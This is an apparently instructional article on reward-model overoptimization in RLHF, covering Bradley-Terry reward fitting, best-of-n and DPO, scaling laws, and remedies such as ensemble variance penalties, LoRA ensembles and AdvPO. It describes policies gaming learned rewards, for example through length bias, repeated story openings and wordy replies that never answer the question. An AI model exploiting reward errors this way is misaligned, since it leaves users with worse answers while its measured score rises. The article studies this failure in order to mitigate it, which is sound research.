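# Penalizing uncertain rewards versus restricting outputs to what the preference data supports

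## Why optimizing a learned reward goes wrong

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the responses that people prefer, after pretraining on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, so developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they choose, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. This procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

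The reward model is only an estimate of people's preferences. It predicts their choices fairly well on responses like the ones they compared and less well on others. Training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. One family of remedies lowers the reward wherever the reward model seems unsure, and the other confines the language model to the kind of response that the preference data covers.

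### From comparisons to a score

The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Preference training starts from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To gather data, developers usually sample two responses to the same prompt from the reference model and ask a person which is better.

Turning such choices into a score requires an assumption about how people choose. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes, and that the chance of a person choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

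$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The reward model $\hat r$ is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Developers fit it by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

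$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Only differences enter the loss. Adding an amount that depends on the prompt alone therefore changes nothing that matters, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove: the predicted preferences stay the same and so does the best policy.

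The labels are noisy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### Three ways to use the score

The standard objective rewards a high score and charges for moving away from the reference model:

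$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers usually optimize this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in many small steps.

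Best-of-n sampling needs no further training at all. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score:

$$y = \arg\max_{y_i}\, \hat r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

A larger $n$ means harder optimization. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the reference model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$. Each further nat in the bound takes roughly 2.7 times as many samples. Many papers state the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, two answers are equally likely and one is better. Selection can at most double the better answer's probability, however large $n$ becomes, so the true divergence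 never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that $n$ samples hardly ever repeat, as one would expect for long free-form text.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The KL-penalized objective has a known solution, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

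$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO still learns a reward from the same limited comparisons, but it represents that reward within the policy as a ratio of probabilities.

### Measuring the damage

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with different KL penalties to vary how strongly each one optimized the reward model, then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, human preference fell well short of what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. This is called overoptimization, where the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

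Tracing the effect in detail with human labels would be expensive, so most of the evidence comes from a setup that uses a reward model's labels instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the setup with openly available models. They also ran it with a quarter of the labels flipped, since human annotators disagree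 about a quarter of the time.

The arrangement is cheap and repeatable, but the gold model is also learned and has its own flaws. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples is a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is about a pothole, and its gold score is 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

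In a more recent and worse case, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against reward models that pick the better of two stories. They rated the policies with a 32-billion-parameter gold model that matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out human-written pairs. In one run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line at the point where the gold rating peaked. So a gold rating that keeps rising is weaker evidence that a policy is improving than a falling one is that it is getting worse.

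### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward, measured as the gain over the initial policy. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The first formula is a parabola. It peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$ and is back to zero at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Halving $b$ doubles the best attainable gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and comes down more slowly.

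The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Their reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

KL divergence is a reasonable measure of optimization pressure within one method, but it is unreliable for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

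The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a language model grading answers against written criteria, rather than from a reward model of the 2022 kind. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions this way, using a cheaper language model as the training judge and a stronger model from another developer as the gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

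### Why the gold score turns down

Many kinds of error in a reward model do not cause the true reward to fall under optimization. The 2026 paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n under it cannot make responses systematically worse.

Random noise does no worse than slow the climb, at least in the textbook case. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and Gao and colleagues work out the exchange rate: each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

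$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of a point of true reward. The fraction is below one, so the proxy promises too much. It is also always positive, so the gold reward would never decline. The researchers read this effect into the constant $a$.

True reward declines only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. Suppose the longer of two compared responses was usually better. A reward model can fit those data by rewarding length, which does no harm until the policy produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length adds nothing or hurts. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this kind by having labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher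 only 62.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues expect such failures outside the training data to account for most of the constant $b$, and therefore most of the decline, although their experiments do not isolate the cause.

The true reward need not peak at an intermediate level of optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and then improve. The pattern depends on how the learned reward's errors line up with the responses that optimization favours.

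### What moves the peak

Larger reward models help. In the 2022 experiments, $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, and for reinforcement learning a single value of $a$ fit all sizes. Raychev and colleagues found that gains continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy. Among reward models that gave only a verdict, one with 14 billion parameters trained a 4-billion-parameter policy better than any smaller one did.

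The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and both peaked at nearly the same divergence. When Raychev and colleagues used reward models that reason before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320.

More data helps too, though less than one might hope. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies in the 2022 study were barely better than chance, and going over the same 2,000 four times did not help, while four times as many fresh comparisons did. Beyond that threshold more data gave better gold scores, but the researchers found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model the rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$, and a policy that stays within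 $K$ nats of the reference model after $M$ comparisons can gain at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, every other response is average as far as anyone can tell, and the best of $2pM$ normal draws lies only about $s\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean.

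Ten times the data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. For best-of-n that is ten times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the height of the gold peak followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ reached 0.990, so the square root is hard to confirm for that proxy, but growth is clearly logarithmic or slower. The good fit is perhaps surprising, because the theory assumes that rewards are independent. Under that assumption, a label on one response carries no information about a similar one, whereas the purpose of a reward model is to generalize between similar responses.

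### Three sources of error

The errors in a learned reward have different causes, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another.

Some error comes from having too few comparisons. Several different reward models fit a small, noisy dataset about equally well, and training produces one of them by chance. Adding more comparisons of the same kind reduces this error, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points.

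The reward model can also be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. If the reference model produces a certain kind of response once in a million, 100,000 comparisons will most likely contain no example of it, yet a heavily optimized policy may produce it every time. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited data from the reference model may not solve this problem. The argument applies when no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, which is normally the case. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to one stretch of a curve, adding more points from that stretch does not make the line fit the rest of the curve.

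This also explains why accuracy on a fixed test set can be misleading. Raychev and colleagues saved a reward model at several stages of training and used each version to train a policy. The policy trained with a version that had 79.2% accuracy got a better gold rating than the one trained with a later version that had 82.3%.

Collecting fresh labels on the policy's current responses directly addresses the mismatch. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new gold labels, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when they kept the data from every earlier round. For most variants the gains levelled off after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained in every variant they tried.

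The last group of errors comes from the labels themselves, or from reducing them to one number. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a single reward function cannot represent people who want different things, so the majority's preferences prevail, and that labels record approval, which is not the same as benefit. In their example, option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise puts it at 0. Comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, although B has an average recognized value of 4. More comparisons would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Gold-and-proxy experiments cannot detect such errors because they treat the gold label as correct by definition.

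### Two remedies, and what holding up would mean

The standard objective already contains a brake in the KL penalty, though in the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues it had much the same effect as stopping early. Both remedies aim the brake better. The first subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)\big]$$

Here $u(x,y)$ estimates how unsure the reward is and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. In the version of Coste and colleagues, $\hat r$ is the average score of several reward models and $u$ is the variance among them. The second remedy leaves the reward alone and limits the choice of responses:

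$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(y\mid x) = 0 \;\text{ wherever }\; \pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x) < \varepsilon$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the compared responses and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. The responses above the threshold make up the support of the data.

The penalty depends on the uncertainty estimate $u$ being large where the reward is wrong. Otherwise, a response with a large enough mistaken score is still selected. The restriction doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, but it excludes every good response outside the support and doesn't correct the errors of $\hat r$ within it. Neither formula corrects wrong labels.

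Avoiding overoptimization is not a sufficient test, because a policy that never moves away from the reference model passes it and gains nothing. It also matters how high the gold reward climbs and how much of the gain survives when optimization continues past the best point. Raychev and colleagues report both for their reward models. Policies trained on bare verdicts usually peaked higher. Between their peak and the end of training, they lost an average of 60 points of Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses, compared with 130 for policies trained on reasoned verdicts. How much of the gain survives matters more in practice than in experiments, because a developer without a gold model sees only the proxy reward, which keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked.

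## How reward uncertainty is estimated and subtracted

A reward model gives each response a score but does not show how reliable that score is. The preference probabilities calculated from the scores do not show this either. If two responses have equal scores, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whether people are evenly divided or the training data contained nothing like these responses. The uncertainty $u(x,y)$ therefore has to be estimated separately, and the most common method is to measure disagreement among several reward models trained on the same comparisons.

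### From several scores to one

Coste and colleagues build the ensemble from $k$ copies of one pretrained language model, usually five. Each copy is trained as a reward model with the same data and settings but a different random seed, which changes the starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples. The members should give a response similar scores when the comparisons in the training data are enough to determine its quality. When they are not, the scores depend on the random seed and spread out.

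During optimization, all $k$ reward models score each response from the policy. A fixed rule combines the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ into one number, which PPO or best-of-n uses as it would a single model's score.

Small differences in training can produce large disagreements between reward estimates. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, attached ten output layers to one model with 2 billion parameters, trained them on about 50,000 comparisons, and scored the preferred responses in four test sets. In every set, the median variance across the ten scores was above 3, a standard deviation of at least 1.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1.7 raises the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 50% to 85%. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied across output layers, so the layers' scores differed by more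 than a constant offset.

Coste and colleagues tried three rules for combining the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores dilutes an error that only one member makes, but it ignores disagreement between members. If one member in five overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2. Taking the minimum, called worst-case optimization, is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. It has no penalty strength to tune, but it becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows, because the lowest of ten scores tends to be below the lowest of five.

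The variance penalty has an adjustable strength, $\lambda$, whose effect depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a $\lambda$ that works for one ensemble may be far too strong or too weak for another. Subtracting the standard deviation instead, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did in *Helping or Herding?*, avoids this problem.

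### Why the scores need a shared zero point

The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the constant added to all rewards for a given prompt. It is harmless with a single reward model, but the constant can differ between members of an ensemble.

Suppose reward model A gives two answers scores of 12 and 11, and reward model B gives them 1 and 3. A scores the first answer higher by 1 point, and B scores the second higher by 2. Taking the minimum score for each answer gives 1 and 3, which are B's scores, so A has no influence. Subtracting 10 from both of A's scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, but A's scores are now 2 and 1, and the minimum is 1 for both answers.

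The constants also distort the variance. Before the subtraction, the variance is 30.25 for the first answer and 16 for the second, so the first looks more uncertain. Afterwards the variances are 0.25 and 1, so the second looks more uncertain. The mean favours the second answer by half a point either way.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point during training by adding a small term to the loss,

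$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_w)+\hat r(x,y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

with $\eta$ small and positive. The term pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero without favouring either response. *RewardUQ* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of uncertainty estimators, uses the same term and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity scores, do not have the problem, because the ratings themselves supply a zero.

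### Three responses and five reward models

Suppose five reward models with a shared zero point score three responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 1, −1 | 2.4 | −1 | 0.28 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B has a higher mean score than A, but its scores have a variance of 4.24, compared with 0.004 for A. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts 2.12 points from B's mean and leaves B far behind A. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.09 puts A ahead, so $\lambda$ does not need fine tuning here. Ranking by minimum score also puts A first.

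The scores don't show whether B is actually bad. Three members may overrate it, or the other two may underrate it because it is a good answer of an unusual kind. The penalty lowers B's reward in both cases.

Response C is bad. It could be a long, confident reply that never answers the question, which all five members score 4 because they have learned to reward length. Its mean and minimum are both 4 and its variance is zero, so it wins under every rule and for every $\lambda$. A rule that uses only the members' scores cannot detect an error they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real example, a wordy, unresponsive reply that every member of their ensemble rated favourably.

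### One formula behind the three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with a distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of $1/k$. An imagined adversary may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $q$, but pays a price proportional to the KL divergence between the two. The cautious reward is the worst result the adversary can achieve once the price is included:

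$$\tilde r = \min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each probability $q(r)$ to zero, using a multiplier $\mu$ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

$$r + \beta\Big(\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} + 1\Big) - \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]}$$

The adversary thus shifts weight towards low scores, exponentially in how low they are. Taking the logarithm of $q^*/p$ and averaging it under $q^*$ gives the price, which is $-\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[r] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The first part cancels the expected reward, leaving

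$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

In finance, this quantity is called the entropic risk measure. For response B with $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the weight on the member that scored −1 from 20% to 87%. This lowers the expected score to −0.68, and the penalty for changing the weights adds 1.14, for a total of 0.46.

A very large $\beta$ makes any change to $p$ too expensive, so $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, all the weight moves to the lowest score and $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum. The variance rule comes from assuming a normal distribution. If the reward is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}] = \exp(-m/\beta + s^2/2\beta^2)$, and so

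$$\tilde r = m - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions the formula has further terms, which depend on skewness and on how heavy the tails are. The variance rule drops them. B's scores are far from normal, and the approximation fails badly when $\beta$ is small:

| $\beta$ | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ |
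|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.84 | −18.80 |

At $\beta = 10$ the adversary is so constrained that B still beats A. At $\beta = 0.1$ the variance rule gives B a score of −18.80, although no member scored it below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members' scores could produce that value. Response C stays at 4 throughout because the adversary can only reweight the members' scores.

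The derivation appears to remove the need to tune $\lambda$. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ to penalize the adversary and to weight the KL penalty on the policy, so choosing $\beta$ also fixes $\lambda$. But they note that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. In their main PPO runs, Coste and colleagues combined a KL coefficient of 0.01 with $\lambda = 0.5$, whereas the formula would have set $\lambda$ to 50, subtracting 212 points from response B's score. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a hand-tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, which do not match the actual size of the errors. This is plausible, but $\lambda$ would still need tuning. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and has no training runs that might test the explanation.

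A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $k$ members is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Optimization makes the error worse, because a search over many responses tends to find those for which the five-member estimate happens to be too low. The exact formula is also unreliable with few members, because it is biased upwards and, at small $\beta$, a single low score dominates it. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, despite its failure at small $\beta$.

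Uncertainty about a reward is not automatically a reason to lower it. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment leads to the same expression with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages over the possible rewards. Uncertainty then raises the score, and at $\beta = 1$ response B scores 3.51. The argument for subtracting is that a policy trained to maximize the score will learn to produce overrated responses and avoid underrated ones.

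### Charging for the move instead of the response

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward unchanged and use the ensemble's variance to penalize moving away from the reference model more heavily on uncertain responses. In the version they analyse, the squared change in each response's probability is weighted by the variance of its reward. A response with an uncertain reward then tends to keep roughly the probability that the reference model gave it, whereas subtracting a penalty from the reward would lower that probability.

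Weighting the limit on policy changes by reward uncertainty provably lowers the chance that the policy ends up worse than the reference model, compared with an unweighted limit. The proof assumes that reward errors are normally distributed and independent across responses, which rules out shared errors such as a bias toward long responses.

The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to continue the openings of film reviews. Forty policies were trained with the KL penalty on each response multiplied by the ensemble's disagreement, and 40 with ordinary PPO. The penalties were tuned so that both groups ended equally far from the reference model. A larger reward model then scored the results. The reference model averaged 0.19, the uncertainty-weighted policies 0.22 and the ordinary ones 0.34. The uncertainty-weighted policies varied much less, with a variance of 0.012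 against 0.06, but their average lead over the reference model was only about 0.3 of their standard deviation, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary policies. These figures give little sign that the weighting made a bad outcome less likely, which was the point of the theorem.

### Sharing one network

PPO already keeps several models in memory, and a full ensemble of five reward models adds five more to store and run on every response. For a fixed compute budget, each must also be smaller than a single reward model could be, and larger reward models are more accurate. To save memory and compute, most alternatives keep one large network and vary only a small part of it.

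The simplest version puts several output layers on a shared network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three output layers on a network with 1.3 billion parameters and took the minimum of their scores. Under PPO, the gold reward was similar to that of three separate reward models, and the shared version needed one pass over the training data, while each separate model needed three. They cite Gleave and Irving's earlier finding that, on summarization tasks, disagreement between output layers was only weakly related to actual error. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the type of task explains the difference but did not test this.

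Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, vary more of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a small correction $BA$, where $A$ has only a few rows and $B$ only a few columns. Five such corrections, or adapters, can share one copy of $W$. Zhai and colleagues found that adapters trained from different random starts were too similar to give a useful uncertainty estimate, so they added a term to the training loss that increases the differences between adapters.

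The term works on the five $A$ matrices stacked on top of one another. The stack has no more independent rows than a single adapter if all five adapters are identical, but it can have five times as many if they are all different. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is impractical to optimize directly, so Zhai and colleagues increase the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) divided by a measure of its overall size. The division ensures that enlarging the weights alone brings no benefit.

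The penalty is the standard deviation of the five scores, minus the average standard deviation over all responses seen so far. Zhai and colleagues also keep the KL penalty, but argue that it is too weak on the responses that most need penalizing. For a single response, the KL penalty is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the policy produces a poor response only rarely, and less often than the reference model would, the logarithm is negative and the response gets a bonus. They would like to penalize distance from the data distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$, but nobody can compute that distribution when the responses came from a mixture of people and models. They use the uncertainty estimate instead, assuming that reward models disagree more about responses that the data distribution would seldom produce.

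With a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue data, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.5% for a single fully trained reward model to 71.0% for an ordinary adapter ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a small model on summaries, the corresponding figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%, so the extra diversity made no difference. Diversity had a clearer benefit during optimization, where the diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range of KL divergence. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply over the first 50 nats, so it differed little between good responses and those of an overoptimized policy at 50 to 100 nats.

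In summarization runs with four random seeds, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still clearly overoptimized. With the penalty, overoptimization disappeared, and the final gold reward was higher although the proxy reward was lower. The penalized policy also beat ordinary RLHF on dialogue, but that evidence is weaker because the gold model was smaller than the reward models under test (3 billion parameters versus 7 billion). Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too large for good responses close to the training data.

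The five adapters all modify the same pretrained network, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about which changes to that network the preference comparisons support. If the network already represents flattery and helpfulness in much the same way, all five adapters confuse the two in the same way, and their disagreement does not reveal the error. Forcing the adapters apart also means that part of their disagreement comes from the extra training term and would be there even if the data were sufficient to determine the reward.

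### Measuring distance from the training data

A single reward model can also supply an uncertainty estimate without any ensemble. Its last step is simple: the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\hat r = \phi^\top e(x,y)$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the embedding as reliable, because it comes from pretraining on a huge amount of text, and the weights $\phi$ as doubtful, because they come from the preference data alone. They collect the embeddings of all the compared responses into one matrix and measure how unfamiliar a new response is:

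$$M = \rho I + \sum_{\text{compared } y} e(x,y)\,e(x,y)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}$$

Here $\rho$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible, and $b$ sets the width of the confidence interval. Suppose the embedding had two directions, with $M$ equal to 1,000 along the first and 10 along the second. A response whose embedding has length one along the first direction would get an uncertainty of $0.03b$, and one along the second would get $0.32b$, so a hundred times as much data cuts the uncertainty to a tenth. $M$ needs to be inverted only once, after which finding the uncertainty of each new response takes very little computation. Some of the penalties used with best-of-n sampling are also based on measuring novelty.

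Zhang and colleagues prove that $u$ plus a constant bounds the error in the reward with high probability, if the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition. Real networks have finite width, so the formula's usefulness depends on how well $u$ tracks their actual errors. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model and recorded responses every ten PPO steps. On both dialogue and summaries, $u$ rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, chosen to match the proxy in total size, did not rise steadily on summaries, and using five models did not help.

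Their second proposal changes how the uncertainty enters the objective. Subtracting $u$ from each response separately allows every response its own worst-case weights, even though no single set of weights could be the worst for all of them. Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) looks for one set that is worst for the policy as a whole:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M \le b}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{good}}}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\text{good}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

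The fitted weights are $\hat\phi$, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_M$ allows larger departures from them in directions where the data are thin. The responses $y_{\text{good}}$ are acceptable answers, written by people or produced by the starting model, used for comparison. The inner minimum has an exact solution, which subtracts $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$, where $g$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the good ones. Averaging a separate worst case for each response never gives a higher reward than taking one worst case for the average, so this penalty is milder than the response-by-response version.

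Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the policies' answers. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty on each response vs PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with good answers added | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
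| AdvPO vs AdvPO without good answers | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| AdvPO vs ensemble of three smaller models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

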